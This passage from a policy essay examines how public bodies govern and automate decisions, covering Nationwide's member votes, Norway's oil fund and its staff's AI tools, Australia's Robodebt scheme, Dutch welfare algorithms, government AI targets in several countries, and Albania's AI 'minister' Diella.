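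Another test is whether members turn up when something important is at stake. Fagor's members did within six months, so their empty meetings did not mean they had lost the power to act. Nationwide's conversion vote in 1998 drew far more voters than its recent meetings. But its contested election in 2026 drew about 618,000 voters, some 50,000 fewer than the year before, so most members who stay away were probably not waiting for a rival candidate.

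Nationwide says that more people switched their current accounts to it than to any other brand. This is good evidence that they like the service, but not necessarily that they are satisfied as owners. Being able to leave also protects customers from the worst effects of a bad board. But those who leave take none of the society's reserves with them, and the remaining members lose a critic.

Nationwide could test how much Quick Vote adds to the board's majorities by sending a random tenth of its voters a form without it for the next annual meeting. If about as many of this group voted and they approved the board's proposals by similar margins, the large majorities would reflect real support. If support fell to the 55 per cent that the 2025 figures imply for members who voted item by item, much of the board's majority would have come from the design of the form. The society would also need to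 ask a sample of members who did not vote whether they knew about the election and what they thought of the choices.

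## Norway's oil fund and its use of AI

Norway's citizens all share in its oil fund, and their only vote that affects it is in parliamentary elections. The fund has no members' meeting, so nobody can measure its owners' interest by turnout at one.

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Since 1996 the state has paid its income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests the money abroad, mostly in the shares of about 7,000 companies. In October 2026 the fund was worth over NOK 22 trillion (more than two trillion dollars), or nearly NOK 4 million for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

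### Who may decide what

Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund for the finance ministry through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM's *Governance model* describes the chain of delegation from parliament to the senior managers. The government chooses the nine members of the bank's executive board, according to the Norwegian government's *GAPP Principle 7*, and the bank's governor chairs the board.

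| Link | What it may decide | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The law on the fund, and any change that matters for its overall risk | Elections |
| Finance ministry | The mix of shares and bonds, the rules for managing them and the ethical guidelines | Parliament must support the important choices |
| Norges Bank's executive board | How to carry out the ministry's mandate and, until November 2025, which companies to exclude on ethical grounds | The mandate |
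| NBIM's chief executive | Internal policies and the tasks of senior managers | The board's rules |
| NBIM's staff | Which shares to buy and sell, and how to vote them | A cap on how far they may depart from the ministry's mix |
| AI tools | No investments so far, though they help to time trades | The staff who use them |

Politicians make the choices that matter most for the fund's value. The ministry sets a benchmark index, a list of shares and bonds with a weight for each, and NBIM has to stay close to it. In a March 2026 white paper, the government estimated that about 97 per cent of the fund's value came from the money the state had paid in and the return on that index. Two academics it commissioned estimated that NBIM's own choices added a little over NOK 400 billion after costs between 1998 and 2024, about 2 per cent of the fund. If parliament wanted a safer fund, it could lower the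 share of equities, now 70 per cent, and NBIM would follow. The arrangement therefore does well on the direction test in financial matters.

The ministry may not tell NBIM which shares to buy or how to vote them. This prevents the kind of favours to political friends that researchers found at Pakistan's state banks. It also means that voters can change the rules but not NBIM's individual decisions under them.

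### What the software does and who checks it

By March 2026 about half of NBIM's roughly 700 employees were writing their own AI tools with Claude, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*. Employees mostly use the tools to gather information. The tools monitor the fund's companies for ethical and financial risk, help staff prepare for meetings with those companies, and simulate contract negotiations. AI also analyses when to trade, which reduces the cost of buying and selling, but it does not choose investments.

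NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, has pushed hard for all this. He once called companies that fail to adopt AI "complete morons", and in 2025 he warned his staff that anyone who did not use it would never be promoted. In May 2026, Tangen (2026) told parliament that all 680 employees used AI daily and that NBIM had reached its target of a 20 per cent gain in productivity. The evidence for the gain is weak because it comes from an internal survey in which employees reported on their own use, and people whose careers depend on using AI have a reason to say that it helps. The trading figures are better evidence because they measure money. NBIM cut its trading costs by 30 per cent, or NOK 4.8 billion, between 2023 and 2025, although AI was only one of several causes.

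For now, people read what the software produces and make the investment decisions themselves. Stian Kirkeberg, the head of machine learning, told Reuters that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would eventually make limited decisions while people monitored them. NBIM is not doing this yet because the tools still make errors. Monitoring is a weaker check than approval, especially for decisions that can't be reversed. If an agent sells too many shares, a colleague can buy them back the next day, usually at a small cost, but a bad vote at a shareholders' meeting can't be retaken.

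The software may already have the most influence in screening, where it affects which companies people look at. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of the 7,000 companies are seriously breaching ethical standards, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive about 200 alerts, 63 of them justified, and a small team could examine them all. The other seven offenders would raise no alert, so nobody at NBIM would have a reason to look at them. Any screening tool has this weakness. Reading the alerts more carefully does not help, so somebody with other sources has to find the missing companies.

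Journalists sometimes find problem companies that NBIM's monitoring misses. The Council on Ethics, whose members the finance ministry appoints, should do so more regularly, because it investigates the fund's companies independently of NBIM. In August 2025, however, Norges Bank promised to share its new AI monitoring tools with the council, according to European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny*. The tools will let the council cover far more companies, but if it comes to rely on them, it will tend to miss the same companies that NBIM does.

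The ministry's regular outside reviews focus on returns. They would probably show eventually if AI was losing the fund money, but would reveal much less about whether the ethical screening worked.

The central AI team had only ten people in October, according to Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026). They can hardly inspect everything that some 350 colleagues build, so whoever wrote a tool presumably does much of the checking. Replacing Claude with a rival model would be fairly easy, but most of the alternatives are also American. In a letter to the ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), Norges Bank's leaders acknowledge a wider reliance on US technology companies, describing their services as very important to the bank itself.

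### Votes at 10,873 meetings

In 2025 NBIM voted at 10,873 shareholders' meetings and followed the company board's recommendation on 94 per cent of the resolutions. That percentage is weak evidence of whether the fund is a passive owner, because most resolutions are routine, such as approving the accounts or re-electing a director to whom nobody objects, and even a careful owner would usually support the board on them. NBIM voted at more than 40 meetings per working day, so it must settle most votes by applying general guidelines, which is the kind of work an AI agent could soon take over.

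If each meeting had ten resolutions, the remaining 6 per cent would amount to about 6,500 votes against a board's advice. These votes may not change much, since the fund usually owns only 1 or 2 per cent of a company. In November 2025 the fund voted against a plan to pay Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, up to $1 trillion in shares, but more than three-quarters of the votes cast were in favour. Tangen told parliament that many other investors have scaled back their work on climate plans and workers' rights, which leaves the fund with fewer allies.

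NBIM can also influence companies before a vote. It publishes its voting intentions five days ahead, so other shareholders can vote the same way, and it meets company boards in private, where a proposal may be changed or dropped. The voting record doesn't capture this influence. It also doesn't measure the influence of Norwegians, because neither ministers nor voters have any part in deciding how NBIM votes.

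### The dispute over ethics

For about 20 years the Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should exclude or place under observation. Norges Bank's board made the decisions, and the council's advice became public. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), a unanimous parliament affirmed in 2021 that the fund had two equally important ethical aims: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations.

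The two aims conflicted in 2025, after revelations that the fund owned shares in companies with links to Israel's war in Gaza. In August the bank's board excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose construction machinery the Israeli military was using. The US State Department disapproved, according to IPE, a magazine about pensions.

Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, thought the reasoning behind the Caterpillar decision could soon apply to a large American technology company. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) recounts his fear that selling such a company would reduce returns and conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund. On 23 October he argued to parliament that the fund's ethical rules should be reviewed. On 4 November parliament voted to suspend new exclusions and asked the government to carry out the review. Three days later the government appointed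 a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank.

The council could not have forced the fund to sell anything, because Norges Bank's board made the final decisions. But if the board had rejected the council's advice, it would have had to do so publicly and explain why Caterpillar's machines were worse than another company's computers.

Under the interim rules, the council still looks for offending companies but only passes their names to Norges Bank, which can talk to them, vote against their boards or sell the shares as an ordinary investment decision. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that the council no longer publishes its warnings but still publishes advice to readmit excluded companies. The public can therefore learn when the council thinks a company has improved, but not when it thinks one has become worse.

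Critics say the suspension has already weakened Norway's influence. In August 2026 Cecilie Hellestveit, a former member of the council, argued that the country had lost its power to promote ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*). In February Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, had described the opposite danger, that what strengthens confidence in the fund at home may weaken its position abroad (Devdiscourse, *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*). More than half of the fund's investments are in the US, where the government could retaliate.

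Gjedrem's committee proposed in its report of 15 October 2026, NOU 2026:11, to keep the council but end its right to recommend a particular measure. The council would assess the risk that a company was seriously breaching ethical standards, and Norges Bank would choose what to do, normally trying to influence the company before excluding it. The fund could also buy shares in nuclear weapons makers based in allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The bank would still publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) from NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches.

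Tollersrud reports that the council's advice to the bank would stay private. Norwegians would learn if the bank excluded a company, but might never hear of a warning it decided not to act on. So voters could not examine a decision to keep a large technology company, for example.

Most of the immediate reaction concerned nuclear weapons. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that a Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy" and the Liberals called it "enormously problematic", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it and the Conservatives thought the report a good starting point. The shift of power to the bank attracted less anger but will probably matter more in the long run. Tollersrud quotes the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, who called the weaker council an invitation to Norwegian and foreign political interests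 to put more pressure on the authorities. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones, and that the Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance expects this to weaken the fund's climate requirements. The government will now consult the public and then put its own proposal to parliament.

### Who was in control

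On one reading, the owners acted as owners should. A minister thought an arm's-length body was moving toward an outcome the public would regret and said so openly, and parliament changed the rules 12 days later. Voters know who was responsible. Parties such as the Socialist Left, which calls the suspension a mistake, can campaign to reverse it, and Labour needs that party's votes to pass its budget. On the override test, this compares well with the British ministers who left the Post Office alone for two decades. Weighing ethics against pensions is also a political choice, and choosing pensions is not undemocratic.

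The other reading is that the fund's income had already narrowed the choice. The government expects the fund to pay for about 27 per cent of its budget in 2026. Siv Jensen, finance minister from 2013 to 2020, recalls that it paid for one krone in ten in her day, according to Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026). Over five years the fund earned NOK 1,614 billion from the seven largest US technology companies, enough for more than two and a half years of withdrawals at the 2026 rate. But in one Norges Bank stress test, AI disappoints investors and the fund falls by 35 per cent. If the state kept withdrawing the same share of the smaller fund, it would lose more than 9 per cent of its budget. Schneier on Security's essay on the Sanders bill cites Norway as a warning about this dependence.

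By a rough calculation, the fund could exclude one large technology company without much harm, but excluding its ten largest companies would be expensive. Suppose one technology company makes up 4 per cent of the fund's shares and beats the companies that would replace it by five percentage points a year. Excluding it would cost the fund about NOK 31 billion a year, or 0.14 per cent of its value. That is half of the 0.28 points by which NBIM missed its benchmark in 2025, which caused no crisis. The ten largest companies made up 21.3 per cent of the shares at the end of 2025. On the same assumption, excluding them would cost about NOK 165 billion a year, more than a quarter of the annual withdrawal. If the technology companies did worse than the rest, exclusion would make the fund money.

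Norway could therefore have afforded to exclude one company. Stoltenberg's fear makes more sense if the council's reasoning about one cloud computing supplier would also have applied to its competitors, or if Washington had punished the fund for selling. Both fears are reasonable, but they depend on how much of the fund is in American technology, a concentration parliament never voted for. The benchmark index weights companies roughly by market value, so the fund's exposure to these companies grew as their share prices rose. In its September letter, Norges Bank advised the ministry against capping the weight of any company or sector. It had found that lower caps would have reduced returns since 1994, and that a cap on one sector would miss much of the exposure to AI, because companies in other sectors also depend on it. This is sound financial advice, but following it leaves the fund dependent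 on American technology.

The suspension formally passes the direction test, because parliament could have kept strict exclusions if it had preferred them. But parliament's preferences may have changed to fit the budget. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, describes how people stop wanting what they think they cannot have. When parliament unanimously ranked ethics equal to returns in 2021, the rule had mostly excluded companies the fund could easily do without. Four years later, parliament suspended the rule before the council had recommended selling any large technology company.

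Both readings are partly right, but the second explains more of what parliament chose, since the minister himself gave returns as a reason. This does not show that the vote was a sham, because any owner considers the cost of a principle. The council's defenders have yet to say how large a cost they would accept, and few ordinary Norwegians have had a chance to say what they would accept. In 2025, the 56 members of the Citizens' Assembly for Norway's Future spent several months discussing how the country should use its wealth. However, seven civil society organisations commissioned the assembly, according to *The Citizens Assembly for Norways future recommendation report*, and only those organisations promised to accept the result.

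Parliament could reduce the dependence by spending less of the fund's money, without changing its investments. Larger withdrawals make it harder to vote for excluding profitable companies. The government's guideline links withdrawals to an expected real return of 3 per cent a year, and according to its white paper they should be well below this in a normal year. The withdrawal for 2026, about NOK 600 billion, is roughly 2.8 per cent of the fund's value at the start of the year. In August two former finance ministers from opposite sides of politics, Jensen and Kristin Halvorsen, criticised how readily the government now uses oil money for each new problem.

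## Australia's Robodebt and the pressure on public bodies to automate

Norway's oil fund has no rival that could take its business, yet its chief executive set a 20 per cent productivity target and expected everyone to use AI to reach it. This counts against one of the better arguments for public ownership. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives firms to replace people with machines. If so, a public body without competitors should be free to keep its staff, and its owners could take their time over which decisions to automate.

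The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave a reason to expect this in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). He wanted to know why state firms under socialism wasted so much. An ordinary firm has a hard budget constraint, meaning it covers its costs from sales or closes. A Hungarian state firm that lost money could usually get a subsidy, a tax concession, easy credit or permission to raise its prices. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers of such firms gained more from pleading with the ministry than from cutting costs.

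Suppose software could do the work of 100 clerks for £1 million less a year. A private firm whose rival bought the software would have to buy it too or risk losing customers. A state firm with a soft budget could keep the clerks and ask the ministry for the extra million.

But managers who expect a rescue also have little to fear from a bad investment, and Kornai thought this was why socialist firms always wanted to invest more. A soft budget should therefore weaken both the pressure to automate and the pressure to drop a system that does not work.

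Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these ideas because no competitor forced the government to adopt it. People could claim social security benefits only from the Department of Human Services, through an agency called Centrelink.

### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office recorded the total each employer had paid them over a longer period. For years the department had compared the two records, and its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

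Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, investigated it and published its findings in July 2023. The former judge Catherine Holmes led the inquiry, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview. Under the new system, the person had to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or could not prove what they had earned, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.

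Someone might have earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights they claimed benefits from January to June. The software would have divided the A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and treated them as earning A$1,000 in each.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
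| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$530 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | A$0 | A$530 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$0 | A$0 |

The table simplifies the rules of the time. The full benefit is A$530, the first A$100 of earnings does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 60 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$540, leaving nothing. The software would therefore treat 13 payments as mistaken and calculate a debt of A$6,890. With the scheme's usual 10 per cent penalty, the bill would be A$7,579, although the person owed nothing.

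Averaging gives the right answer only when somebody earns the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the Commission, points out that this was unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. It was especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The department knew this from its own 2014 analysis, which found that more than 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand.

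Replying did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the correct yearly total without any warning that the software would then average it. Others could not find payslips up to five years old, which the department's website had told people to keep for only six months.

### Savings that ministers had already counted

The idea came from officials in the department's compliance branch, who were under pressure to recover more money. It suited Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, who had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government included it in a 2015 budget package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

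To save that much, the department planned to review 866,857 old mismatches. At the previous rate of 20,000 a year, this would have taken 43 years, so the savings depended on taking officers out of the process. The department even left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously investigated in a year.

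Once the budget included the savings, any minister who stopped the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere. According to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the focus on delivering the promised savings meant that "it was never an option to stop". Ministers instead extended the scheme to five more years of tax records, and the budgeted savings eventually reached A$4.772 billion.

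Many people warned the two departments involved. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law, while Human Services ran the payments.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law | Human Services left averaging out of the proposal to cabinet, which said that the method of assessing income would not change |
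| Mid-2015 | About 60 per cent of people in the pilots did not respond | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it |
| From 2016 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging | Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income |
| 2017 | Consultants from PwC found serious deficiencies | Human Services never took delivery of their report |
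| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice as a draft |

The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people in the same position could not use them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had the best chance of stopping the scheme. In early 2017 he asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice. Officials withheld the 2014 advice before sending it with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. His report in April 2017 concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. Ministers quoted this for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. As with the Post Office and Horizon, the people checking the system relied on facts from the people running it. The Ombudsman's independence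 made this worse by making the departments' account more believable.

### Putting a person back in

After weeks of bad publicity, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system used averaging. This put a person in the process but did not change the rule that person had to apply. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging to calculate between 52 and 66 per cent of debts.

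The Commission nevertheless called the removal of people a key factor in the harm. Under the earlier system, officers could phone an employer and find out that a debt was wrong. Some officers also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. The Commission found that Campbell did not engage with them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states will find AI attractive partly because, unlike officials, it does not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Taylor's challenge failed, but a fully automated department would have had no officers to raise one.

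### What it cost

Two recipients' Federal Court cases in 2019 led to the end of the scheme. The department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling on income averaging. It tried to avoid a ruling in Deanna Amato's case too, but in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging.

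The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The scheme had saved about A$406 million, less than a tenth of what ministers had budgeted, and had cost A$971 million to run and wind up. That left the government A$565 million worse off. Many recipients suffered lasting distress. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

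The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and the group's lawyers appealed in September 2024, by which time the Commission had uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they settled. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and a judge approved the deal on 23 June 2026. This would be A$3,800 each if shared equally among the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that seems to be the cancelled and refunded debts, which the government had no right to collect.

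Few people faced personal consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services about the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the commission cleared four others, including Morrison. The commission did not seek criminal charges because key admissions were inadmissible in court.

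A private company that sent out thousands of false bills would also harm people, but its customers could leave and it would have to cover its own losses. Centrelink's claimants had nowhere else to go, and taxpayers covered the loss. This fits Kornai's second prediction, that a soft budget lets a bad system survive. His first prediction fits less well, because the department automated about as fast as it could.

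### A simple rule, and the Dutch learning model

Robodebt used a simple rule, not AI. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to use AI, but Data61, a national research body, advised that the data might not be good enough. Programmers instead wrote fixed instructions that the software could not depart from. A modern AI system might have noticed that a student who left a job in December probably earned nothing in March. It would then have made fewer mistakes, but the department would still have had a savings target and no legal basis for the debts. Fewer obvious mistakes might also have made the scheme harder to expose, because the newspaper coverage in December 2016 focused on the absurd debts.

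Unlike Robodebt's, the software in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal learned from data. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which parents' claims its staff should examine, which scored, among other factors, whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Staff saw a high score but not the reasons for it. They often demanded that a family repay a whole year's benefit or more over a small error, such as a missing document, and tens of thousands of parents fell into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, so its staff, like Robodebt's managers, had a financial reason to find debts. The two cases suggest that the kind of software matters less than what officials gain from its results and how easily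 the people affected can challenge those results.

### What takes the place of competitors

Government departments cannot go bankrupt, but finance ministries can cut the budgets of even those that do their jobs well. This is the main difference from Kornai's firms, which their ministries tended to rescue. A department that has promised savings is under even more pressure because it must deliver them by a fixed date.

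Public bodies also compare themselves with one another. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen, in southern China, announced that it was using 70 "AI civil servants" for tasks such as checking documents, and other local governments soon publicised their own. An agency that does nothing while its neighbours announce successes looks backward, even if nobody has checked whether those successes are real.

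Suppliers add to the pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. This is a cheap way to gain customers that may later find it hard to leave, because their staff will have rebuilt their work around the product. Paying suppliers by results is riskier. Australia paid Robodebt's debt collectors a commission on what they recovered. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. The companies earn a share of the money saved. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the Dutch and Australian cases show that this may do little to protect patients if the clinician sees only what the software provides.

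Kulveit and colleagues also argue that rivalry between states matters, because a country that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. On this view, even a state monopoly faces competition, because the state that owns it competes with other states. The argument is strongest for armed forces. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued in an AI strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. He also wanted the military to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Rivalry does much less to explain why welfare offices automate, since Australia would not have fallen behind another country by checking payslips.

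### Targets and results in Britain, the United States and China

In January 2025 the British government estimated that fully digitising public services could be worth £45 billion a year. Two months later it told departments to cut their administrative budgets by about 15 per cent by 2030, with AI as one of the main ways to do it. There is little evidence that AI will save that much. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 civil servants, participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial and found no solid evidence that time savings were making staff more productive. Users wrote summaries faster, but their spreadsheet analysis was slower and worse.

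Both trials used early versions of the tools, and newer ones are much better. But the budget cuts will take effect on schedule whether or not the tools save money, and this is where Britain has come closest to copying Robodebt. A department that has already lost the staff will find it hard to admit that the software cannot do their work.

The US Government Accountability Office found that AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove barriers to its use, but it kept some safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety, including human oversight and a way to appeal.

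Pressure to cut spending led to a cruder use of automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. In 2025 a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team wrote a program that used AI to pick contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the program read only the first few pages of each contract and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything.

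China's central government owns about 100 large companies through a single commission, and some of them face hardly any competition. State Grid, for example, supplies electricity to more than a billion people. In February 2025 the commission told the companies to use more AI and to include it in their plans for 2026 to 2030. Within weeks, Chinese media reported that nearly half of them had installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. That August the government set national targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

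These figures measure adoption, not results, and a company can meet such a target by installing a chatbot that few people use. The central authorities seem to have noticed this problem, because in October 2025 they told government bodies to treat AI as an aid to officials and to avoid wasteful projects. The instruction to the companies is still the clearest evidence against the idea that public ownership relieves the pressure to automate, since the owner itself applied that pressure. An owner could also tell all its companies to slow down, which private rivals would struggle to agree on. Sanders's bill, however, would forbid its fund to coordinate competitors.

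### Public bodies that slowed down or refused

Some public bodies have turned automation down. Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and adjusted it to remove a bias against migrants. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the city had tested the model on real applications in 2023 and found it no better than its caseworkers at choosing which ones to investigate. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and was now biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city could drop it because officials had said in advance what it had to achieve, and because the caseworkers were still there to do the job. The soft budget also helped, because Amsterdam's welfare office had no rival to fear and the city could write off the money it had spent.

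Britain's Department for Work and Pensions dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to speed up disability payments, the Guardian reported in January 2025. Officials had found that such tools needed to be reliable and thoroughly tested before wide use. A prototype is easier to stop than a scheme whose savings are already in the budget, and Australia had budgeted for Robodebt's savings before the pilot began.

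Courts can stop a system even when the government wants to keep it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, which combined data from many Dutch agencies to identify people likely to commit benefit fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had brought the case. The judges held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had made a mistake about a particular person, which would have been almost impossible because the system was secret.

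The closest comparison with Robodebt is another Australian case. In July 2024 Australia's employment department stopped cancelling the benefits of job seekers who had repeatedly missed requirements such as appointments. A 2022 change in the law had required officials to consider each person's circumstances first, but the system kept cancelling payments without this step, and nearly 1,000 people lost their benefits. The department acted late but without a court forcing it to, a year after the Royal Commission had named the officials who ignored legal advice on Robodebt.

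In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of them about the budget process. It recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question when it goes to cabinet. It also recommended that departments publish the rules behind their automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. In its reply, quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government said that a new legal framework could be clear and transparent "while harnessing the speed, cost and efficiency benefits" of AI and automation.

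## Albania's AI minister and officials who rely on AI advice

Robodebt took human officers out of decisions about benefits, but ministers still had to answer for the scheme. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appeared to go further when he announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as the minister in charge of public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). More than a year later, there is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender.

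### A chatbot with a cabinet title

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Citizen Digital's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* reports that the chatbot handled nearly a million interactions and issued over 36,000 documents within a few months. This work was useful, but issuing a certificate from the state's own records takes little judgement.

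The promotion changed very little in law. On 12 September the president, Bajram Begaj, signed a decree appointing Rama prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The list of 16 cabinet members that Begaj approved three days later did not include Diella. DW points out that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The government's website nevertheless gave Diella a page as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault cites that page.

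On 18 September, while presenting his programme to parliament, Rama played a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. In the scripted video, the avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition MPs, who already disputed the result of that May's election, banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

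A month later the avatar was still answering simple questions on e-Albania. The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026 the government said Diella's decisions would be auditable but had still not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

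### The agency that built it

In December 2025 AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest. Special anti-corruption prosecutors were examining 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining government servers, that they suspected had been decided in advance, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. The prosecutors accuse senior officials of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash.

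These are allegations. IntelliNews reported in mid-August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted anyone, and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. Later that month, a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of leading the group was arrested, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Rama has called AKSHI a success story and said there was a rush to arrest its director, according to BalkanWeb.

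If the allegations are true, an incorruptible evaluator would probably have missed the methods used. Suppose a tender for server maintenance requires bidders to have maintained three government systems in the past five years, and only one company has done so. An AI that applied this rule correctly would reject every other bid. If a rival withdrew an appeal under threat, the AI would have no appeal to consider. To catch these abuses, someone would have to ask who wrote the requirements and why the rival withdrew.

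The arrangement also did badly on the information test. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes, so Rama was responsible for the software, the agency that ran it and the government whose spending the software was meant to clean up. Kayser-Bril warns in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that putting such software in charge of procurement allows corruption on a new scale.

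### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority.

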